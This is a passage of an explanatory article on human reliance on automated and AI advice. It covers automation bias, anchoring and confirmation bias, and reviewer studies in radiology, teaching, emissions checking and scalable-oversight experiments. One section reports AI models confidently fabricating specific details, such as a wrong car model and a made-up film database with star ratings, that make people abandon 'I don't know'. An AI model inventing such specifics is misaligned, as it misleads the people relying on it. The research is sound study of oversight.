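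The evacuation studies recorded where people walked, so they do not show whether people believed in the route or simply obeyed the robot. Colin Holbrook, whose Merced laboratory runs similar experiments, is interested in both. In UC Merced's *How I AI*, he says he wants to understand when people feel "no longer personally responsible" because a robot is in charge.

An earlier study by Holbrook's group comes closer to testing belief. UC Merced's *Study* (2024) reports that about two-thirds of participants in simulated life-or-death decisions changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them. The researchers had told them that the robot had limited abilities and could be wrong. Its advice was random, so its disagreement gave them no reason to reconsider.

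### What makes a machine look like an authority

A chatbot has no uniform or body, so people judge it largely by its words. Confident, specific wording is persuasive partly because it suggests that someone has checked. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked several models what vehicle the character Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The correct answer is a 2008 Toyota Aygo. Step 3.5 Flash named a 2007 Fiat 500 and added that the car suited Monica's practical and resourceful nature. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a 2016 Toyota Auris and cited a database of cars in films, including its star rating for the entry.

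Details like these have some value as evidence when they come from a person, because someone who makes up a model year risks their reputation. They are much weaker evidence from a language model, like the smooth replies that Goldman distrusted.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues studied the wording and length of models' explanations. Participants saw a model's answer to a question and its explanation, then estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, and called the difference the calibration gap. They also measured a discrimination gap, which is how much better the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones than the participants' estimates did.

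A reviewer can be well calibrated and still be bad at discriminating between right and wrong answers. If an AI is right 80% of the time and a reviewer is 80% confident in every answer, the reviewer is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, so it can't help them decide which ones to check.

Participants who saw the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations to express the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their uncertainty that was missing from their usual explanations. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so the gaps may now be larger or smaller.

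Labels can make a machine seem more expert. The robot in Robinette's experiment had its supposed expertise written on its side, but nobody tested the same robot without the words, so their effect is unknown. Holbrook's 2024 study suggests that labels warning of a machine's limits do not reliably prevent deference.

A human shape may help a machine seem authoritative, as the gap between 69% and 49% suggests, but it can also make people trust the machine less. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that people become more suspicious of a humanoid robot that makes errors, especially if it is an expressive conversation partner. In the Merced experiment, however, most people still followed a humanoid that had admitted two errors, possibly because an emergency leaves little time to act on a suspicion. Robinette's team had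 similarly found that, in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

### Losing the "I don't know"

An overseer who cannot judge an answer should say so, because the organisation can then send the case to someone who can. Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as a character's car or the colour of a cartoon turtle, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions so that the AI would usually be wrong, because when advice is good, over-reliance is hard to distinguish from sensible trust.

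In the first experiment (314 people), some participants could ask the AI model Step 3.5 Flash each question, though they never saw its name. People without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people with access to it 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new participants, using stored wrong answers from the same model. People without AI then declined 44% of the time, and people with access to it 3%.

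In the other three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Experiment 2, the researchers explained this rule once, at the start. In Experiment 3, they repeated it with every question in case people had forgotten, and in Experiment 4 they also showed the AI's answer automatically.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
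|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Experiment 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, people without AI gave an average rating of 29.6 and got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence matched their performance almost exactly. People with AI gave an average rating of 75.9, about two and a half times as high, but got 10% right. When money was at stake, AI access roughly doubled average confidence, from 37.7 without AI to 73.5 with it.

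*AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports the fall from 44% to 3% alongside a fall in accuracy from 27% to 9% and a rise in confidence from 30% to 76%. No single experiment produced all three results. The 44% comes from the repeat of the first experiment, the accuracy figures are averages over several experiments, and only Experiment 2 measured confidence.

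Financial incentives made people ask for advice less often, down from 5.27 to 4.53 of the six questions in Experiment 3, and people with AI access got more answers right. But they still did worse than people without AI, and they still rarely declined to answer. Under the payment rule, an answer was worth giving only if it was more likely to be right than wrong. On the average results in Experiment 3, someone who declined every question would have lost nothing, while someone without AI access would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions and someone with it about 36 cents.

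Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people readier to say "I don't know", but that AI advice would weaken this effect. The prediction about AI advice failed in all three experiments. In Experiment 3, money raised the share of declined questions by about nine percentage points without AI and six with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rise with AI, from 2% to 8%, was the larger relative increase because people with AI declined so few questions without payment. People with AI advice could therefore still recognise that they did not know an answer, and a small payment led some of them to say so.

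People usually take too little notice of advice. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, even where averaging it with their own would have been more accurate. But in the film experiments, access to AI cut the share of right answers by about two-thirds when no money was at stake, so it must have led some people to give up right answers they would otherwise have given.

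Part of that fall in accuracy may come from the scoring. For Monica's vehicle, "a car" counted as correct, so people without AI could score with a vague guess, while those who copied the AI's specific but wrong vehicle model could not. This would exaggerate the loss of accuracy, but not the fall in "I don't know" answers.

The choice of questions is a more serious limitation. Participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the AI. Leading models of mid-2026 often answered five of the six correctly, though all of them failed on Monica's car. Expecting an AI to know about films was therefore not unreasonable, and with a better model participants' confidence might have been about right. None of the experiments offered advice from a human film enthusiast, so they do not show whether people would give up "I don't know" as readily for a human adviser. Marcoccia and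 colleagues suggest that the fluency of the AI's answers may have made people more willing to answer, but they did not vary fluency, and trust in AI or simply having an answer available could have had the same effect.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether an AI assistant gave correct answers. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, participants who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender. Their results support the findings above on accuracy and confidence, but they don't address the one on "I don't know" because Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people were willing to decline to answer.

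Professional overseers differ from these participants in two ways that could have opposite effects. A radiologist has far more at stake than 60 cents, which should encourage caution, but also works with a system that is usually right, which makes accepting its answer more reasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test large stakes or reliable advice.

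## Accepting too much or too little automated advice

Many ideas about misplaced reliance come from aviation, because airline pilots worked with machines that are usually right long before radiologists did. Jovchevski and colleagues recount a 1992 simulator study in which Kathleen Mosier's team had pilots deal with an engine fire. An automated checklist advised some of them to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of those pilots did so, although other instruments contradicted the advice. Only 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

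### Commission, omission and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice, or its silence, despite available evidence to the contrary. Following wrong advice is an error of commission, such as shutting down the wrong engine because the system recommended it. Failing to act because the system raised no alarm is an error of omission. For example, a pilot might fail to correct an altitude drift shown on the altimeter because the autopilot gave no alert, or a radiologist might miss a cancer that the AI did not mark.

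Accepting false advice is a sign of bias only if the person had access to evidence against it. A pilot who follows a false instruction when every instrument agrees with it is unlucky rather than biased. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude cases in which people had no realistic chance to check, for instance because their workload was unreasonable. If a company allows its reviewers ten seconds per case, the errors they miss are little evidence of bias.

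Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked. Someone can be complacent for years without making an error, as long as the machine happens to be right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016. He reported driving past motorway exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Within weeks, another driver died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several warnings to keep hands on the wheel.

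Deferring to a machine because it knows more can be sensible, but it becomes automation bias when available evidence shows that the machine is wrong in this case. People may also follow a tool they distrust to protect themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment software could predict behaviour but preferred to use it because it reduced their professional risk. Using the software for this reason is closer to obedience than to bias, and teaching the judges to be more sceptical would not change it.

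### Why reliable systems are hard to watch

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they couldn't automate. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators are also likely to be bad at taking over, because machines tend to fail in unusual situations and skills fade without practice, so better automation leaves operators less prepared to step in when they are needed.

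Bainbridge also described the operator's task as impossible when a computer makes decisions because people make them badly. The operator cannot check each decision properly and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. This problem applies directly to expert AI.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows how a handover can go wrong. Ice made the aircraft's speed readings disagree, and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew then put the plane into a stall and did not recognise it, despite the warnings. Kahn and colleagues partly blame too many confusing alerts, and report concern that automation had also eroded pilots' skills by giving them few chances to fly in difficult conditions.

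Rare errors make checking seem like a waste of time. Suppose each check takes two minutes. If one answer in 20 is wrong, a reviewer will come across an error about every 40 minutes. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer will come across one about every 33 hours, and may still fail to spot it. In most weeks, a reviewer who skips the checks will face no consequences, and so will wrongly learn that the checks are unnecessary.

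Some direct evidence suggests that better systems make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters given a high-quality AI evaluated CVs less carefully and performed worse than those given a deliberately imperfect one.

### Mental shortcut or excess trust

Jovchevski and colleagues compare two explanations of automation bias. The first is that people save effort by using the machine's advice instead of searching for information themselves. They don't need any particular respect for the machine, since they would be just as willing to use another shortcut. The second is that people overrate the machine. They may look at the contrary evidence and still follow the advice because they believe the machine is more likely to be right.

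The shortcut explanation fits an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students used a simulated prescribing system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice increased errors of commission by 65.8% and errors of omission by 33.3% compared with no computer support. The students had looked up less of the information that could have exposed the bad advice.

Excess trust better explains the results of a game in which players decided whether to cooperate with a partner. They first studied the partner's past choices and formed their own view. Among those who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when an AI recommended it. The same recommendation from a human expert had no significant effect. Laziness about looking for evidence cannot be the reason, because these players had already examined it.

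A study of 28 pathology experts is harder to interpret. They estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 cases they dropped their own estimate for a conflicting one from the AI. This improved the result 29 times and spoiled a correct estimate 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as automation bias, about 7% of the assisted estimates. The experts may have been unsure of themselves and deferred for good reason, but Jovchevski and colleagues argue that confidence is irrelevant, because trust is excessive whenever it exceeds what the system's performance warrants. But one can only judge that over many cases, and a split of 38 to 29 could easily arise by chance if deferring made no difference on average. Time pressure did not make the experts defer wrongly more often, though it made the resulting errors larger.

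People may follow wrong automated advice because they trust computers too much in some conditions and because they are taking a shortcut in others. Linda Skitka and colleagues, who favour the shortcut explanation, found in early work that belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether people followed wrong advice when the contrary evidence was in plain view. They think attention and effort matter far more when people have to look for the evidence. Organisations should therefore make checking quicker if their reviewers take shortcuts, and show reviewers where the system fails if they trust it too much.

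### Radiologists with a wrong reading in front of them

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports the experiment described earlier, in which radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. They used BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Moderate experience gave little protection against wrong suggestions. Moderately experienced readers who received one chose the correct rating 24.8% of the time, only five percentage points more often than inexperienced readers. Only the most experienced group did clearly better, and it had just five members, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

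The drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong overstates the harm of bad advice, because it is measured against the readers' accuracy when the AI was right. Right suggestions presumably raised that accuracy above what the readers would have managed alone. A fairer baseline is the same readers' accuracy without the AI.

In the Nottingham experiment reported by AuntMinnie, Yan Chen's team made that comparison by having ten readers interpret mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 40 cancers, 14 of which the AI had missed. The readers' sensitivity fell on those 14, as described earlier, so their mistakes were errors of omission.

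Eye-tracking showed that, on the missed cancers, the readers' gaze settled 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without, for an average of 0.54 seconds each time instead of 0.56. They therefore spent about 10% less time looking steadily at the image, which seems too little to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. The readers may have seen the same suspicious features and judged them harmless because the AI had not marked them. That would make excess trust a likelier cause than the shortcut, although an average over a whole reading could hide a failure to look at the spot where the cancer was.

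Oddly, the readers did better with AI on cases where it raised a false alarm. They correctly cleared 39% of these, compared with 21% unaided. In one normal mammogram, the AI marked three areas but gave them suspicion scores of only 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged that image on their own, compared with two when they used the AI. The low scores may have reassured the readers, but they always used the AI in the later round, so practice may also have helped.

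Experience seems to protect readers more fully against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries on 20 scans. When the AI wrongly marked something, inexperienced readers' ratings of "unremarkable" fell from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group had only three readers, so these differences reflect the individuals more than their level of experience.

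### Teachers checking marks

Few radiology experiments can separate trust in AI from trust in any second opinion. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) separated them in an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers by changing only the stated source of the advice. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI, and a list of which of the five answers were right. The suggested mark was too harsh for some teachers' exercise, which had four right answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the others', which had one right answer and deserved a 2.

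In the harsh case, the teachers' own marks differed from the fair mark by an average of about 1.4 points when the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.6 when it came from the AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased this error by 0.30 points, or 22%. In the lenient case, the label made no significant difference.

The effect is small compared with the error both groups made. Teachers who thought a colleague had set the harsh mark were still off by 1.4 points, even though they had the right answers in front of them. Most of the error is therefore not specific to AI, and may come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer seen.

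Younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers seemed to defer more to the harsh AI, but the estimates for the groups overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution about them. If the pattern is real, it would be a problem for employers who choose their most enthusiastic users as reviewers.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness makes an AI look competent. In the harsh case, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the label's effect. This explanation is shaky. The teachers rated the grader after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying that choice. They also rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it was more able.

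### Checking figures from company reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 people a task closer to routine office work. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. They had to accept the figure or flag it as wrong. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. They varied three things: whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, whether people who flagged an error also had to type the correct value, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75.

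The extra work of typing the correct value made people flag fewer figures. They let more errors through but rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but this difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. Missing more errors in exchange for fewer false rejections would still be a bad trade in most safety checks.

Neither the bonus nor the first three figures made a meaningful difference. The second result is surprising because three errors in a row should make people suspicious. Participants may not have noticed the errors, or may have judged each table separately.

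In a study by Beck and colleagues, people's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall. This does not show that sceptics are better reviewers in general, because four of the seven figures used for scoring were wrong. Flagging every figure would have scored 57% and accepting every figure 43%. Sceptics also rejected more correct figures, which could easily make them the less accurate group with an AI that is right 95% of the time.

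Some mistakes came more from ignorance than from bias. Participants caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke the reporting rules. One figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% handled it correctly. People who lack the necessary knowledge can accept too much and reject too much in the same session, and telling them to trust the AI less will help only with accepting too much.

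### Losing the skill to disagree

The most discussed medical test of Bainbridge's warning about fading skills involves colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. According to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a higher share reduces patients' later risk of bowel cancer and death.

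In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of the 648 after. The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell in every centre, but by very different amounts, and that exposure to AI was associated with 31% lower odds of finding an adenoma after adjusting for factors such as the patient's age and sex.

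The loss may be less serious than it sounds. Among patients with at least one adenoma, doctors found an average of 0.22 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, before AI and 0.28 after. Combined with the overall detection rates, this gives about six advanced adenomas per 100 examinations in both periods, so the missing growths were mostly less advanced. Doctors found cancer in 0.8% of patients before and 1.2% after, but these were only six and eight cases, too few to show a real change.

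The study also does not establish that AI caused the fall, because Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without it. Patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from earlier patients in ways the analysis missed, or the clinics may have become busier. Doctors might also have kept their skills but tried less hard when the AI was off. That would still harm patients, but hospitals could reverse it more easily than a loss of skill.

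Later evidence is mixed. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* contrasts the observational result with a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. The risk that doctors who use AI will lose skill is plausible but not yet firmly established.

### Patriot and AEGIS

Employers can encourage or discourage reliance on automated systems through their rules and training. Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army's Patriot missile system with the US Navy's AEGIS system. Both track incoming aircraft and missiles, can fire automatically, and allow a person to halt an attack.

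The Army made automatic operation the default for its Patriot missile system. Its guidance from 2002 explained that operators would have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. A review also criticised its training for emphasising routine drills over judgement. The argument about speed was a good one for ballistic missiles, but in the Iraq war of 2003 Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people in coalition aircraft. In some of these incidents the system was not fully automatic, and a person confirmed the target. Jovchevski and colleagues add that the operators had noticed that some displays were wrong.

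The Navy gave people a larger role. Several trained sailors help identify a target, and a 1991 manual warns them that the equipment for telling friend from foe may be faulty. Yet in 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships to carry AEGIS, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending.

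The comparison shows that organisations can train people to use similar machines in very different ways, and that giving people more say does not remove the danger, because they can reject correct advice from a machine. A few accidents in two different wars cannot show which policy is safer, and the manual came out three years after the airliner was shot down.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

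In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named the tendency to reject good automated advice "algorithm aversion". They asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do as students, and to choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had seen the model's forecasts and results were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They had also seen it make mistakes, which they forgave less readily than a person's.

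Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. They gave people identical advice on questions such as how much someone in a photograph weighed, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants moved their own estimates further towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's answer and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

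These findings are compatible because the experiments differed. Dietvorst's participants had watched the algorithm fail, whereas Logg's had not. The participants also had different alternatives to the algorithm, and people may rate an algorithm above a stranger but below themselves. The subject of the advice matters too. RetailWire's *Are humans biased against AI-driven recommendations?* describes research in which more than 3,000 participants preferred AI advice about practical qualities and human advice about experiences and sensations.

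Beck and colleagues list other influences from earlier research, including how difficult the task is and how much people know about AI. In one study, people relied on a system more, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. In Beck's own experiment, early errors had no such effect. One possible reason is that Dietvorst's participants learned how far off each forecast had been, while Beck's had to find the errors themselves, and people have little reason to avoid an AI if they don't see its mistakes.

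Reviewers who distrust an AI in general can still accept a particular piece of bad advice from it. The Greek teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague, but they corrected its harsh mark less than they corrected a colleague's. Staff could therefore complain about an AI tool, refuse to use it for some work, and still approve its errors.

### People and AI together, compared with either alone

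If people sometimes accept too much automated advice and sometimes too little, the practical test is whether a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23).

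The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
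| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision, as an overseer does, so their results support the earlier calculation in which a reviewer improved a weak AI's answers and made a strong AI's answers worse.

The effect also depended on the task. Pairs showed losses when they chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), and tasks of this kind made up about 85% of the results. They showed a gain when they created content (g = 0.19), but it could be due to chance. The losses may have been shrinking, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

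An update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), suggests otherwise. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, with almost no overlap with the earlier studies. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The agents may also have misread papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Since the analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, we can probably learn little from it about the leading models of late 2026.

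Neither analysis weighted errors by the harm they would do, so some pairs that scored below the AI alone may still have prevented the more serious mistakes.

In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. This is a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned separate parts in advance, so researchers had hardly tested the main alternative to human review during most of the period when companies were adopting it.

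## Seeing the AI's answer first: anchoring and confirmation bias

In most of the experiments described so far, people saw the AI's answer before settling on one of their own. This makes anchoring and confirmation bias more likely. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and it may explain most of the Greek teachers' marking errors. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out or overweight evidence that fits what one already believes.

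Suppose an insurer's AI estimates that a flooded kitchen will cost £12,000 to repair. One claims handler, who would have said £7,000 without the AI, thinks the figure is too high and cuts it to £10,000. This is anchoring, because the handler rejected the AI's figure but stopped too close to it. A colleague who believes the AI's figure shows confirmation bias by asking only expensive builders for quotes and dismissing a £7,000 quote as a sign of poor work. Unlike confirmation bias, anchoring doesn't start from a belief, so it can affect someone who disagrees with the AI. More quotes would probably help the first handler, but they might only make the colleague more confident.

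Tversky and Kahneman gave the classic demonstration of anchoring in 1974. People watched a wheel of fortune, which the researchers had rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the 10 and 45% among those who saw the 65. The 55-point difference on the wheel shifted the median estimate by 20 points, or about 36% as much, although everyone could see that the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

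An AI's answer is usually much better evidence than a number from a wheel of fortune, so moving towards it is often sensible. This makes anchoring hard to detect in ordinary work. A doctor who shifts a rating towards the AI's may be making good use of advice. Only a comparison with the right answer, or with the rating the doctor would have given alone, can show that the shift was too large.

### How a check can strengthen a wrong answer

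Checking an AI's answer can make confirmation bias worse, even though it should protect against both biases. Suppose a reviewer without legal training asks an AI whether a court would accept a witness's account of what somebody else said. The AI says yes and names an exception to the rule against such evidence. The reviewer looks up the exception and finds that it exists, that courts use it, and that the AI described it accurately. None of this shows that the exception applies to the case, and it doesn't, because of a condition on a page the reviewer had no reason to open. After 20 minutes, the reviewer has found nothing that contradicts the AI and is more confident in its answer than before.

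A search that finds nothing wrong is still some evidence for the answer. The ratio used earlier for a second expert's agreement has an equivalent here:

(chance of finding nothing wrong if the answer is right) ÷ (chance of finding nothing wrong if the answer is wrong)

Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, which is odds of three to one, and the reviewer's search never casts doubt on a right answer. If the search exposes only one wrong answer in ten, finding nothing wrong should multiply those odds by 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, which raises the reviewer's confidence from 75% to about 77%. A reviewer who believes the search exposes six wrong answers in ten will instead multiply the odds by 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, and end up about 88% confident.

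When the search fails to expose a wrong answer, even a careful reviewer will become slightly more confident in it. But a careful reviewer's average confidence across all wrong answers should fall. In this example it falls from 75% to about 69%, because the search exposes one wrong answer in ten and confidence in those drops to zero. The reviewer who overrates the search ends up with an average confidence of about 79% in wrong answers, which is higher than before the search. A rise in average confidence in wrong answers is therefore a sign that people are misjudging what their checks have shown.

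### Twenty minutes of research

Gabriel Recchia and colleagues looked for this in an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias*. They work on scalable oversight, methods meant to let weaker judges evaluate more capable systems. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already completed a small version of the task, and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, or translation into Lojban, an invented language that almost nobody speaks.

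Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model, with its reasoning, and stated their confidence again. This setup, in which a judge sees one AI argue for the answer it chose, is called open consultancy. The researchers told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Participants next spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using other AI, and gave a final estimate.

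To help them find the AI's mistakes, half of the participants also received guidance from the same model, in the form of six questions to research. The guidance did not improve their accuracy. People with it got 73% of the questions right and people without it got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who accepted every AI answer without research would have scored 75%.

Participants became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. In written comments on such cases, they often said they had found nothing against the AI. One reported "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and felt able to put 100% on the wrong answer. Another, who had not really understood a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The second comment is closer to deference than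 to confirmation bias, because this participant knew the research had failed and fell back on the AI's general record.

The research did help participants pick up some signs of error, since they moved towards the AI's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. The AI's guidance did not make those signs clearer. People who had it moved towards wrong answers just as much as people without it, and towards right answers less.

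One of the Lojban questions shows how guidance can mislead a reviewer. Participants had to choose between two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that differed only in using *klaku* or *krixa*. The guidance sensibly gave priority to looking up these two words. But it also suggested checking the translation of "At the funeral, I" and of "can only", which were the same in both options. Confirming those phrases would show that the AI knew some Lojban, which might make its answer look better supported, but it could not help anyone choose between the options.

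Specialists reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions the AI had got wrong and judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among suggestions the AI had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. The experiment therefore tested mediocre guidance, and better guidance might have helped.

Paying people extra for right answers did not solve the problem either. The researchers paid the first 67 people a flat $17.50 per question. The other 39 could earn an extra $15 for each right answer on 45 of the questions, and were told more clearly that they could take longer than 20 minutes. In the first group, people with the guidance did slightly worse than people without it (72% compared with 74%). In the second group they did not, but confidence in wrong answers still rose after the research, according to the longer version of *Confirmation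 bias*.

Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation of the ten people's scores was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 among people who saw the AI's answers without guidance. A person who always accepts the AI's answer scores exactly 75%, so the narrower spread would be expected if most people in that group usually ended up with the AI's answer. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answers held the best researchers back.

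Although the averages are similar, information is lost when reviewers adopt the AI's answer. Suppose a reviewer who has not seen the AI's answer is right 73% of the time, the AI is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on about 615 of every 1,000 two-option questions, and about 89% of those shared answers will be right. An organisation could accept the shared answers and send the other 385 questions to a specialist. If the reviewer has adopted the AI's answer, their agreement doesn't help identify which answers are more likely to be right. The true benefit of independent review would be smaller than in this example, because some questions are hard for everyone and real mistakes are therefore rarely independent. It is still the basic case for having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer.

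Recchia and colleagues describe their result as strong confirmation bias. Average confidence in wrong answers rose when it should have fallen, which supports this interpretation. However, everyone saw the same 12 wrong answers, and for a few of those questions the evidence that was easiest to find may have favoured the wrong side. The researchers also did not randomly assign anyone to do the research without an AI answer, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the rise came from seeing the answer first. People may have overestimated how thorough their search was, and they might have made the same mistake about an answer of their own.

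The researchers stress that they tested simple methods on two-option questions with judges who were not experts. They say the results are little evidence about the prospects of scalable oversight in general, or about stronger methods such as a full debate between AI systems. Confirmation bias may also be weaker when answers are easier to check.

Another concern is that people may guess what the AI would say without being shown it, which has been called implicit consultancy. Someone assessing whether a capable model is trustworthy may already expect it to do well, because it has been right about so much else. Hiding the model's answer would not remove that expectation.

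### An early success re-examined

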